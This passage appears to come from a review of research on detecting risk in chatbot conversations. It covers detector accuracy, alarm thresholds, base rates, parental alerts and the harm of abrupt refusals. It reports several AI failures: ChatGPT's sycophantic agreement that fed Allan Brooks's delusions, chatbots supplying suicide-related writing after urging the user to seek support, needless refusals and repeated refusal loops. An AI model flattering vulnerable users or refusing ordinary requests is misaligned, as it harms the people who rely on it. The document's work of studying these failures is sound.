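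Mishra and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the three signals and five simpler measurements, such as the length of each reply. It was trained only on artificial conversations, but it ranked 91.9% of such pairs correctly in a set of 972 that included attacks written by people. This is a large improvement, but Qwen3Guard, a freely available safety model, reached 99.7% on the same set. All of these conversations had only three user turns, so the results are weak evidence of how well either model would do on long ones.

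Mishra and colleagues found that in an existing collection of 1,800 conversations, every risky one had three user turns and every safe one had only one, so a detector could have scored perfectly just by counting turns. They therefore built a benchmark in which every conversation has eight user turns and each risky one is paired with a harmless one on the same topic. Treating length as a sign of danger doesn't improve a detector's score on this benchmark.

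To tell whether refusals are becoming rarer, the framework fits a trend line to the most recent turns, six by default. Mishra and colleagues note that with this default, the signal can't fire until at least six turns after the decline begins, which is most of the chat in their eight-turn conversations. A shorter window would detect declines sooner but cause more false alarms from chance fluctuations.

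### Detecting risk in time

The detectors above look for people trying to misuse a chatbot. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a detector for risk of self-harm and violence against others. Most of the team works at Sword Health, a digital health company. A fast classifier reads each new message together with all the earlier ones and labels it safe, self-harm or harm to others. If it finds risk, a slower model assesses whether the danger is real and current, since people also exaggerate, use metaphors and talk about crises that are over. If the slower model confirms the risk, the system gives the chatbot clinical guidance for its reply.

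Areias and colleagues generated 662 conversations between chatbots and simulated patients, based on real accounts people had posted online. Five psychologists marked the turns where they saw a risk that called for action. In the 400 conversations used to measure detection, the system flagged 92% of those the psychologists considered risky and 15% of those they considered safe. Performance didn't drop significantly as conversations got longer, though only 47 of them had 19 turns or more.

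The system did much worse on individual turns, flagging 57% of those the psychologists had marked as risky. Of the 264 risky conversations, it first flagged risk at the same turn as the psychologists in 55.3%, one turn later in 14.0%, two or more turns later in 20.8%, and earlier in 1.9%. The remaining 8% matches the share of risky conversations it missed altogether.

An alarm that comes a turn late can still be useful. The psychologists also rated the chatbots' replies from the moment the system confirmed a risk. With the added guidance, the estimated probability of a proportionate safety response rose from 62.9% to 88.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5-chat and from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. Areias and colleagues didn't measure what happened after false alarms, which occurred in 15% of safe conversations.

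Forecasting is meant to remove the delay by warning before anything has gone wrong. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, trained a detector to estimate how many turns remain before a conversation becomes unsafe. After each turn, the detector looks at recent changes in the conversation, retrieves earlier material that has become relevant again, and compares the result with the previous turn. It then gives the probability that one, two, three or more than three turns remain. The alarm goes off when the combined probability that the conversation will become unsafe within three turns passes the threshold.

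The classifier gave a warning before 88.3% of failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, and raised false alarms in 12.3% of harmless conversations. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 cut the false alarm rate from 18.6% to 9.8%, but also shortened the average warning from 3.32 turns to 2.07 and reduced the share of failures it warned about from 91.8% to 85.7%.

The detector predicted more failures in longer conversations but also raised more false alarms. In dialogues of up to three turns, it predicted 79.4% of failures and raised false alarms in 5.3% of harmless chats. In dialogues of eight turns or more, it predicted 93.2% of failures and raised false alarms in 19.3% of harmless chats. Lin and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms to the greater complexity of long conversations. Longer conversations also give the score more chances to cross the threshold, which probably contributes.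 False alarms may be an even bigger problem in conversations with hundreds of turns.

When Lin and colleagues used the forecasts to stop conversations in progress, the share of attempts that got harmful content out of the chatbot fell from 71.5% to 45.9%. This reduction is useful but much smaller than readers might expect from the 88.3%. The live tests included strategies that were not in the detector's training data.

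None of the seven types of risk in the study is specifically about suicide or delusion, and the method may not work for them. Someone trying to extract forbidden content steers the conversation toward a goal, but a person's mental state can get worse, improve and get worse again without moving toward one. Lin and colleagues could also identify the turn where each failure occurred, but nobody can identify the turn where a suicidal crisis began.

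### Disagreement about when risk began

Even experts who read the same transcript often disagree about the turn where risk begins. In Areias and colleagues' study, there were 426 conversations in which more than one psychologist saw risk. The psychologists placed its start at the same turn in 61.3% of these, one turn apart in 13.4%, and more than one turn apart in 25.4%. They agreed more on whether a conversation was risky at all. Their agreement was 0.79 for whole conversations and 0.60 for individual turns, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

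This limits any measure of timeliness, because the delay depends on the starting point, as it did with Nora. In the ten-turn example, the running total raised its alarm at turn 7. A clinician who thinks the risk began at turn 4 would call that three turns late. One who chooses turn 9 would call it two turns early, or a false alarm after which the user got worse. When a quarter of expert readings differ by more than one turn, an average delay of one turn may reflect the experts' disagreement as much as the detector's speed.

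The results also depend on how researchers combine the experts' opinions. Areias and colleagues counted a turn as risky if any one psychologist did. That is reasonable when a missed risk could lead to a death, but it means they compared the detector's timing with that of whichever psychologist saw the risk first, which may be partly why the detector was so rarely early. When they used a majority vote instead, the share of alarms about harm to others that were correct fell from 84% to 55%, while the self-harm results hardly changed. The psychologists seem to agree more about what self-harm risk looks like than about when a threat to someone else is specific enough to act on.

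Some comparisons between detectors hold even when clinicians disagree about when the risk began. If two detectors run on the same conversation and one flags it at turn 7 and the other at turn 10, the first is three turns faster as long as the risk began by turn 7. Researchers can also report a detector's delay separately for each clinician, instead of as a single average, so that readers can see how much it depends on whose judgment is used.

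An experiment can partly replace expert judgment when the failures are the chatbot's own. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) took conversations in which a chatbot had given unsafe replies, swapped one passage from the user for neutral text and replayed the rest. If the chatbot then behaved much more safely, that passage counted as evidence. They found a passage with a strong effect in 632 of 1,217 unsafe conversations. For nearly all the others, they had to rely on a language model's judgment. Researchers can't rerun a person's side of a conversation this way, and even with a chatbot they often can't trace the problem to one passage.

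After an alarm, someone reviewing Nora's chats would need to find the guitar and the letter among weeks of messages, and a risk score alone wouldn't help. Subramanian and colleagues trained a detector to classify a conversation and identify the relevant turns. Versions that were better at classifying were sometimes worse at identifying those turns. A company that chooses a detector only for its classification accuracy may therefore give its reviewers a poor guide to which messages to read.

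### Evaluating the whole trajectory

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026, *JMIR Mental Health*) argues that safety tests concentrate too much on the last reply in a short script, and proposes evaluating the whole dialogue. A test would report, turn by turn, whether the chatbot confirms a delusion or makes harm easier, when it first intervenes, and whether it keeps intervening. Most measures of detection delay leave out whether the chatbot keeps intervening, so one that suggests a helpline at turn 5 would score very well even if it went back to encouraging the delusion at turn 6.

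Morrin also recommends methods for studying how long something takes to happen, which medical researchers often use to study survival. Applied to chatbots, they would estimate how many turns usually pass before the first sign of high risk and whether a design change delays it. These methods can also use conversations that end without such a sign, because a 40-turn chat in which nothing goes wrong still shows that any trouble would have taken more than 40 turns to appear.

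Many multi-turn tests last only about five turns, while harmful spirals can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Morrin accepts that short tests are practical but wants researchers to calibrate them against longer, realistic conversations. This matters for detectors as well as chatbots, because a false alarm rate measured on eight-turn dialogues can't be assumed to hold over a month.

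The most demanding part of the proposal is studying the user as well as the text. Two people can write similar things in different states of mind, and psychiatrists know that some of their highest-risk patients say the least. Morrin suggests asking participants after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would still consider evidence against their beliefs, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers could then track participants' sleep and behavior and, with consent, link donated transcripts to health records, including hospital admissions and self-harm.

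The article recommends what research should do and reports no new experiment. Its measures wouldn't settle which turn was the right one to act on, and a person in crisis may also hide how they feel on a questionnaire. But the measures would give researchers evidence beyond a second reading of the same transcript. If users' certainty tended to rise sharply near the turns that clinicians marked, there would be more reason to trust those marks. Otherwise, a detector trained to match them could be learning the wrong thing.

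### The Allan Brooks transcripts

Allan Brooks's chats show what a detector can find when someone runs it afterward. Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. According to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), the chatbot convinced him that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. Adler describes transcripts in which ChatGPT urged Brooks to report security vulnerabilities to the US National Security Agency, encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and treated signals from his future self as evidence that he couldn't die.

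Brooks broke free after about three weeks, with help from Google's Gemini. When he realized that ChatGPT couldn't report the problem for him, he wrote to OpenAI's support team, described the psychological harm and offered the full transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and remembered about him. When he protested, he got a general message about chatbots making mistakes. He wrote again with more detail and excerpts, but still got no sign that anyone had engaged with his report.

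Steven Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, including on safety. With Brooks's permission, he ran the transcripts through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and released as open source earlier that year. They test whether a chatbot's messages show qualities that can reinforce a delusion, such as excessive agreement. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming his "uniqueness".

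At rates this high, the choice of scoring rule hardly matters. If the 85% rate of unwavering agreement held steady, even a simple count would have raised an alarm within the first dozen replies. The classifiers also assessed the chatbot's replies, so they didn't depend on Brooks showing distress. This helps with delusions, since a person who believes he has made a great discovery may sound delighted.

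The sample shows that tools available in 2025 could detect the problem in these messages. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Landymore notes that OpenAI hadn't said whether it used these classifiers on live conversations. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had talked to an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

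It is unclear how useful an alarm would have been at the time, because Adler chose this conversation after it had gone badly wrong and the percentages have no comparison group. ChatGPT may have agreed just as steadily with thousands of people who were planning weddings or revising for exams. If so, an alarm based on agreement would have gone off for them too and would not have singled out Brooks. An overall percentage also doesn't show whether the replies got worse over the three weeks. A detector could have noticed such a change, but if the replies were like this from the first day, it would have measured ChatGPT's usual behavior and found nothing unusual about Brooks's chat.

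OpenAI could answer much of this by running the same classifiers, turn by turn, over a random sample of long conversations, without telling the people who set the threshold which ones ended in harm. That would give a false alarm rate and a likely date for the first alarm in a case like Brooks's. It wouldn't show whether he would have listened to an early warning. He accepted an outside correction from Gemini after three weeks, when he may already have had doubts. In the first week, he might have ignored the same correction, argued with it, or accepted it and ended the chat.

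## How certain a system should be before it acts

Suppose a detector has read Nora's chats up to the point where the household passwords come up, and it estimates a 10% probability that she is in danger. That is easily high enough to justify asking how she has been feeling, but far too low to justify locking her account. The certainty a system needs depends on the action, and basic decision theory shows how.

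### A rule for one decision

Let *p* be the probability that the person is in danger, *M* the harm if the danger is real and nobody acts, and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Few interventions prevent all of the harm, so let *e* be the share of *M* that the intervention prevents.

Doing nothing has an expected loss of *pM*. Intervening costs *F* if there is no danger, and leaves a loss of (1 − *e*)*M* if there is. The system should therefore intervene when

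(1 − *p*)*F* + *p*(1 − *e*)*M* < *pM*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *eM*)

Only the ratio of *F* to *M* matters, so *M* can be set to 100. The other numbers are also invented. A gentle question slightly annoys someone who is fine (*F* = 1) and prevents a fifth of the loss for someone who isn't (*e* = 0.2). It is worth asking if the chance that the user isn't fine is above 1/21, or about 5%. An account ban takes away a harmless user's work, chat history and perhaps a relationship (*F* = 400). Even if a ban removed the danger completely (*e* = 1), it would be worth imposing only if that chance were above 400/500, or 80%.

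A mistaken ban is rated four times as harmful as failing to act on a real danger because *M* is an average over everyone in danger, most of whom would come through without lasting harm. If a rating of 400 for a mistaken ban still seems too high, reducing it to 40 lowers the threshold to 29%. The threshold also falls to 29% if the rating stays at 400 but the danger is ten times as grave, as it might be with a threat to a school.

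The table gives the expected loss from each choice, with the lowest in bold.

| Probability of danger | Do nothing | Ask a gentle question | Ban the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | **3.0** | 3.4 | 388 |
| 10% | 10.0 | **8.9** | 360 |
| 90% | 90.0 | 72.1 | **40** |

Mild and severe actions need different thresholds, so a single "risk detected" setting can't work for both. An action's threshold also depends on the alternatives. The 80% threshold for a ban comes from comparing it with doing nothing. If the system can also ask a question, it should ban only when banning is better than asking, which is above about 83%.

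An intervention with a small downside is worthwhile only if it also helps. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), some replies urged the user to seek support and then supplied the suicide-related writing the user had asked for. If urging the user to seek support prevents only 1% of the loss, its threshold is 50%, even though its downside is no greater than that of the gentle question. If cutting someone off makes things worse, *e* is negative and no degree of certainty justifies it.

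The rule covers a single decision, so it leaves out the value of waiting for another message. Suppose the probability is 85%, the next message will show whether the user is harmless, and a ban one message later would still prevent 90% of the loss. Banning now has an expected loss of 60, all from the chance of banning a harmless user, while waiting has an expected loss of 8.5. Real messages are rarely that conclusive, and Nora could go on for weeks without writing one that is. A question can prompt a conclusive message sooner, so asking one is more valuable than it appears under the rule.

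The rule also assumes that *p* is known. A classifier's score of 0.8 means a probability of 80% only if about 80% of the conversations with that score turn out to involve danger, and a company has to check that against real cases.

### How often an alarm would be right

Danger is rare, which lowers the probability that any given alarm is correct. By OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of 0.15%, 1,500 of every million weekly users have chats with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A detector that flags 90% of these users (90% sensitivity) and leaves alone 99% of everyone else (99% specificity) would raise 1,350 correct alarms. It would also flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, adding 9,985 false alarms, so only about 12% of its alarms would be correct.

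Under the example's invented figures, a 12% chance that a flag is correct is enough for a gentle question but far too low for a ban. To reach 80% with the same sensitivity, the detector could flag only about one harmless user in 3,000. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* cites OpenAI's figure of more than a billion weekly users as of September 2026. At that scale, the original imaginary detector would raise about 10 million false alarms a week.

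Judging single messages makes the problem worse. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. Gizmodo calculated that this was about nine million of the 18 billion messages ChatGPT handled each week. If the detector had the same error rates on messages, about 4% of its alarms would be right, which is just too few to justify even the gentle question.

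These percentages are averages over all alarms. A message that names a plan and a date should be rated far above 12%, and a vaguely gloomy one should be rated below it. This is a good reason to keep the score instead of reducing it to a yes or no.

Another check helps if it makes different mistakes from the detector. If a reviewer with the same error rates looked at all 11,335 alarms and erred independently of the detector, 1,215 correct alarms and about 100 false ones would remain. About 92% of the remaining alarms would then be right, but the reviewer would miss 135 people the detector had found. The reviewer also reads the same text as the detector, so dark fiction that misleads one may well mislead the other.

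### How firm the base rate is

OpenAI called the 0.15% an initial estimate that could change significantly as its definitions and methods improved, and it doesn't appear to have published a newer one. A critique from Georgetown Law (2025), with two former chief technologists at US consumer regulators among its three authors, objected that OpenAI hadn't explained its choice of categories or described its method in detail. OpenAI also hadn't committed to regular updates, and it had warned that later figures might not be comparable. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a future change in the figure comes from a change in users or in how OpenAI measures them.

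The choice of definition can matter more than any of this. A study by McBain and colleagues, summarized in epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), applied one classifier to 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. The share that concerned mental health was 0.21% when the definition required an identifiable person seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90%, about 23 times as many, when it included any mental health content, whoever it was about.

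With those two rates in the earlier calculation, the imaginary detector's alarms are right 16% of the time under the narrow definition and 82% under the broad one. The detector is no better in the second case, and a correct alarm is weaker evidence that someone is in danger, because a student summarizing an article about depression now counts as a correct detection. A company could use the broad definition to make its detector look highly accurate without finding any more people in danger.

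The study's own classifier illustrates the difficulty. On 370 conversations that people had labeled, it had 87% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 67% of its alarms were correct. These figures are consistent with about one in ten of the labeled conversations being positive. If only 0.21% of conversations were positive, the same error rates would make fewer than 4% of alarms correct. The 67% figure therefore depends on the sample as well as the classifier, and it doesn't carry over to a rarer problem.

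OpenAI's estimate is also based on what people write. Some people who write about suicidal plans won't act on them, and others in danger never mention a plan to a chatbot. The 12% is therefore the share of alarms where the conversation contains explicit indicators, and the share where someone is about to come to harm is probably lower.

### Checking after every turn

The earlier figure of 18% for a harmless chat of 200 turns comes from the formula 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*. This is the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* independent turns, where *a* is the false alarm rate per turn. At the same rate of 0.1% a turn, the chance reaches 63% over 1,000 turns. To keep the chance at 1% over 200 turns, the detector could raise only about one false alarm in 20,000 turns.

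False alarms add up when a system checks the same account repeatedly. If it checks each account weekly with a specificity of 99%, and errors are independent from week to week, 41% of harmless users would have at least one false alarm in a year.

These calculations assume that false alarms occur independently at each turn. At the other extreme, one harmless conversation in 1,000 might set off the alarm at every turn while the rest never did. The rate per turn would still be 0.1%, and so would the share of people affected, but a novelist in that group would get 200 false alarms over 200 turns. Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. If a company reports only the rate per turn, readers can't tell whether its system is bothering many people once or a few people constantly, and the second may damage trust more.

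One remedy is to raise the threshold as the number of checks grows, but that delays detection in long conversations, where some chatbots get worse. Another is for the system to remember that an earlier alarm was false. If the man with the guitar has explained that he is emigrating, his next farewell should be treated as weaker evidence of danger. But someone who was fine in March may be in danger in May, so the system should eventually stop relying on the earlier explanation.

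### Errors in deployed systems

Most published error rates come from simulated or selected conversations. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) measured error rates in real chats with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs most of the researchers. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the automated systems' results, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. An auditing language model classified each conversation four times and flagged it if at least three of the four classifications were "risky". It flagged all six, along with five of the other 594.

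The detector had a specificity of 99.2%, yet only six of its 11 alarms were right. The base rate was 1%, almost seven times the 0.15% that OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT users. At OpenAI's rate, only about 15% of alarms from a detector with these error rates would be right. The detector caught every true case, but there were only six, and Stamatis and colleagues calculate that its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

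The audit also shows how a low threshold can overload reviewers. In a batch of 10,000 conversations from September 2025, one positive judgment out of four was enough to send a conversation to clinicians. They received 276 conversations that Ash's live classifier hadn't picked up, and 231 of them contained no risk. The clinicians couldn't sustain the workload, so the team required three positive judgments for the December batch, also of 10,000. This left 68 conversations to review, of which 33 contained no risk.

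The change seems to have done little harm. The 318 September conversations with only one or two positive judgments included none in which Ash failed to offer crisis resources to someone at risk. But this partly reflects Ash's replies, since a missed alarm matters less when the chatbot has already pointed the user to help. If a chatbot offered help less reliably, the same threshold could miss many more of these failures.

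ChatGPT's parental alerts raise the opposite worry, because telling a parent is a severe step that exposes something a teenager may have told nobody else. OpenAI doesn't let parents read chats by default. It may notify them only after automated and human review, and then shares as little as possible. This is a high threshold, so the system will miss some real cases.

Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested the alerts in 2026. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert came. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and spent 15 minutes talking about harming herself without triggering an alert. Others continued for 30 minutes and for an hour, and still no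 alert came. Alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Common Sense Media infers that the system weighs accumulated history and not the severity of what a teenager says.

The headline figures in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) aren't a detection rate, because one conversation contains many prompts and a single alert could cover all of them.

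OpenAI disputes the findings. *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a Reuters report in which an OpenAI spokesperson said that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, so most of the tests may have ended before the alerts were working. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still received no timely alert. If OpenAI is right, the setup delay is at fault and the tests are weak evidence about the threshold. Even then, a family that links accounts during a crisis would have no working alerts for those hours.

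An explicit statement of intent is about the strongest evidence a text can provide, so a high threshold alone wouldn't explain why no alert was sent after one. The decision would be easier to understand if OpenAI considered a mistaken alert very harmful, as it might for teenagers whose parents are part of the danger. But a high threshold can't excuse the assessment's other finding, that ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals it should have made, because mentioning a helpline does very little harm. Common Sense Media had earlier listed the alerts' failure rate and delay among the things the public didn't know. Without those figures and the number of mistaken alerts, nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether it has struck a reasonable balance between missed and mistaken alerts.

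### The case for acting early

The argument for early intervention assumes that signs of danger appear before a crisis and that a chatbot may be the only one to receive them. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst who, before her death, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. One case can't show how common this is, but it does show that a system can't always rely on someone who knows the person better to step in.

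The case for acting early also depends on early action preventing more harm than late action. Suppose a gentle question would prevent 20% of the loss if asked early but only 5% if asked late. The certainty needed to justify asking would then rise from 5% to 17%. It is plausible that acting early prevents more harm, but this is apparently untested. Evidence on mild interventions in general is thin. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI reported that nearly half of teenagers who saw a break reminder paused or ended the chat within five minutes. Without a comparison group that saw no reminder, we can't tell how many would have stopped anyway, and ending a chat doesn't necessarily make anyone safer.

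Early signs must then be informative enough to act on, and the objection is that they look like ordinary talk. If the probability of danger starts at 0.15%, a single sign must be about 33 times as common among people in danger as among everyone else to justify a gentle question. Giving away a guitar surely isn't. Suppose each of Nora's signs is four times as common among people in danger. If the signs are independent, the probability rises to 0.6% after the guitar, 2.3% after the letter to her brother, 9% after the passwords and 28% after the cat. The question becomes worth asking after the passwords, but even after the cat the probability is far too low to justify a ban.

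This calculation treats the signs as independent, but someone moving abroad would give away the guitar, hand over the bills and rehome the cat for the same reason. The later signs therefore add less evidence than the calculation assumes, so the system should wait longer before asking a question, perhaps until the person mentions rehoming the cat.

Chatbots struggle with such cases, according to tests reported in Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). The company Mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each, and the six models it tested generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases. Transluce found that most models were too willing to help with farewell notes and similar tasks even when the user's distress should have been apparent. These results favor more sensitivity to early signs. But Transluce's simulated users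 were all in trouble, so its tests measured missed distress, not false alarms. A chatbot that asked every user about suicide would detect distress well on such a test, but users who weren't in trouble would find it unbearable.

The remaining premise is that a mild intervention does little harm when it is mistaken. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies written with and without safety summaries in everyday chats. This offers mild reassurance that having the extra context available does little harm, but it doesn't show how people feel when a chatbot wrongly asks whether they are suicidal.

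Critics of early intervention worry that people will learn from false alarms to hide their distress. Someone who mentioned a bad week and got a helpline number may not mention the next one. This would be especially harmful because people who set off false alarms by writing about dark moods are probably more likely than average to be in danger later. It would also make the detector's apparent success misleading, since users who stop disclosing their distress produce neither alarms nor visible misses.

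How often this happens is unknown. Stamatis and colleagues say the effect of safety interventions on engagement and help-seeking still needs rigorous study. Their transcripts show how easily a classifier can miss distress. One Ash user had told the chatbot about a private code that used shapes and colors for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages, although the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources. A researcher could test the worry about hiding by randomly varying how readily a chatbot asks about mild distress, then comparing what users disclose over the following months.

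Looking for early signs also intrudes on the privacy of people who never set off an alarm, because the system has to examine everyone's ordinary messages. *F* leaves out this harm because it counts only mistaken interventions. The degree of intrusion depends on who looks and for how long. A chatbot that asks Nora about the guitar uses only what she has just told it. To connect the guitar with the cat five weeks later, the system has to keep a record about her while she still looks like anyone else clearing out a flat. If human reviewers check the alarms, most of the private conversations they open will belong to people who were never in danger.

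## What an abrupt refusal does to a person in distress

A system can correctly detect that someone is in danger and still harm them by how it responds. Suppose Nora, after the message about the cat, writes that she doesn't want to be here any more. The chatbot, which has answered her warmly for five weeks, replies that it can't continue this conversation and gives her a helpline number. If that reply leaves her feeling worse and less willing to call anyone, the hard stop prevents less harm than its designers assumed and may even add to it.

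In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) use the term "Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm" for the psychological harm a chatbot causes when its safety rules make it suddenly end an emotionally charged conversation, especially without any transition or guided close. The harm is "secondary" because it comes from the safety measure rather than the original problem.

### The argument and its support

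Their argument has four steps:

1. People who confide in a chatbot form a sense of connection with it.
2. A sudden cut-off ruptures that connection.
3. The person takes the rupture as a rejection and feels ashamed or abandoned.
4. Having been hurt, the person is less likely to seek help again, from chatbots or from people.

The evidence is strongest for the sense of connection. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh et al., 2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. About a third said they had feared that people would judge them, and about a third had no professional or friend available at the time. Most (79%) were satisfied with the conversation, but that doesn't establish that they felt attached to the chatbot. The survey also included only people who had used AI in a crisis, so it can't show how common such reliance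 is.

Ni and Yang take the idea of a rupture from psychotherapy, where a break in trust between therapist and client can stall treatment unless the two repair it. They concede that a chatbot and its user have no therapeutic alliance, since they lack shared goals, informed consent and professional accountability. *Beyond Attention* (2025) provides a little direct evidence about machines. In its experiment, a robot left some participants out, and they felt excluded. That feeling explained why their psychological needs were less fulfilled, but not changes in their mood. Being left out by a robot in an experiment is much milder than losing a conversation during a crisis.

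The claim that a rupture leads to shame or a sense of abandonment also relies on psychotherapy. Under professional ethics, a therapist who ends treatment suddenly, with no transition, has abandoned the client, and attachment theory suggests that this hurts most when someone has a history of rejection or trauma. Ni and Yang's main example from a chatbot is one anonymized post on the Chinese social network RedNote, whose author described "100% unconditional empathy" until an automated warning about self-harm risk interrupted the chat. The analogy to therapy is loose in one respect, because someone whose chatbot refuses can often open a new chat a minute later, unlike a client whose therapist has left.

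The claim about later help-seeking has the weakest support, because the evidence concerns help from people rather than AI. For *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, Ghosh, Tack and colleagues (2026) ran online focus groups with 30 young adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. Some had become reluctant to reach out after people dismissed or teased them, while supportive reactions made others more willing. *Barriers and facilitators for treatment-seeking in adults* describes a woman who refused help for ten years after a hospital discharged her while she felt she was in crisis. Her case may be the closest human parallel to an abrupt refusal, but other participants with bad experiences stayed hopeful.

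Some people who avoid asking for help would still accept it. In *Understanding ambivalence in help-seeking for suicidal people with comorbid depression*, people who were wary of services after bad experiences often said they would have accepted help if someone had offered it. A refusal that comes with a real offer of help might therefore do less damage than the argument predicts.

People also avoid help for reasons unrelated to chatbots. In a pilot study for *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, 1,083 people with severe suicidal thoughts explained why they were unlikely to contact the helpline. The most common reason, mentioned 259 times, was that they thought talking to a counselor wouldn't work. If someone like this met an abrupt refusal and then didn't call, we could wrongly blame the refusal for reluctance they already had.

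Ni and Yang call their account heuristic, make no definite causal claims and ask for studies to measure how often the harm occurs and how severe it is. Their paper is an unreviewed preprint, which the journal *JMIR Mental Health* stopped considering the day after they submitted it. Their hypothesis is plausible and based on user reports and clinical theory, but nobody has yet measured the effect.

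### What users and professionals say about refusals

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, asked people directly about refusals. They presented the work at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. In August 2025 they surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

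Survey participants read short scenarios in which a chatbot refused someone and rated the psychological impact from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as neutral. Professionals' ratings averaged 4.07 and users' averaged 3.64. Across both groups, the average was 3.49 for the short term (the first minutes or hours) and 4.07 for the long term (days to months or more).

These averages are all close to neutral, but individual ratings varied widely. The standard deviation was 1.70 among professionals and 1.92 among users, so many people must have rated refusals as clearly harmful or clearly helpful. The gap between the groups could easily be due to chance. If each person counted once, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.5, which is larger than the gap (0.43). The groups also rated different mixes of scenarios, because Tang and colleagues gave users scenarios that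 matched their own kind of chatbot use and assigned scenarios to professionals at random.

The better long-term ratings are consistent with a refusal hurting at first and doing some good later, which is roughly the opposite of what Ni and Yang fear. But participants were predicting how a person in a scenario would fare. Only 13 of the 32 users had ever received a refusal while seeking support, and the study followed none of them over time.

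Tang and colleagues searched Reddit and news sites, selected 18 accounts from 2,791 results, and condensed them into seven scenarios. The scenarios lean toward bad experiences because people seldom post about a refusal that went well. This probably lowered the ratings, so the near-neutral averages are, if anything, mildly reassuring about the typical refusal.

The interviews are more informative than the ratings. Tang and colleagues organized them into five phases:

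- **Expectations before the refusal.** One man had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend, partly from newspaper articles and partly from what people told him. When it wouldn't discuss something, he was angry and sad, and felt he was losing that friend.
- **The trigger.** Users often thought the chatbot had misread them. A man over 65 remarked that a single drink now made him tired, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and he should see a doctor. He began to wonder what it would do with the things he told it.
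- **The wording.** Blunt refusals made one woman feel ashamed. Softer ones, which steered her to another topic, seemed gentler to newcomers, but she came to prefer the blunt kind because she could at least tell what was happening.
- **The referral.** The man who had thought of ChatGPT as a friend lived ten minutes from a crisis center, and later decided it had been right to send him for help. A woman with a disability worried that calling a crisis line could bring the police to her door, and said that advice to take a walk outside could be upsetting.
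- **The aftermath.** One user switched to Gemini. Another understood that the chatbot was trying to be safe, but "still felt like nobody could help me". Professionals pointed out that a therapist who has to break a client's trust can work to repair it afterward, and doubted that a chatbot could.

The professionals generally favored referring people to human care because they thought a chatbot's own crisis support was too unpredictable. But one said that giving someone only a crisis number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them".

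These accounts show that some people experience a refusal as a rupture and feel shame, but not that abruptness is the cause. Users also found soft refusals distancing, even though these avoid a sudden stop, and several complaints were about being misunderstood or getting useless advice. Tang and colleagues define a refusal as a failure to engage in the way the user expects. Under that definition, every refusal disappoints someone, and a limit the user expected and accepted might not count as a refusal.

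### Repeating the same answer

A chatbot can also fail someone by refusing repeatedly while the chat stays open. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, generated 2,980 conversations between simulated users and five models, GPT-4o and four smaller ones. One recurring failure was "refusal looping". In their example, a user who is excusing theft argues that the shop has insurance, and the chatbot says it cannot encourage illegal behavior. When the user objects that nobody gets hurt, the chatbot repeats the sentence word for word. Deng and colleagues call the result an "interactional dead end", in which the user escalates or gives up while the chatbot's response stays the same.

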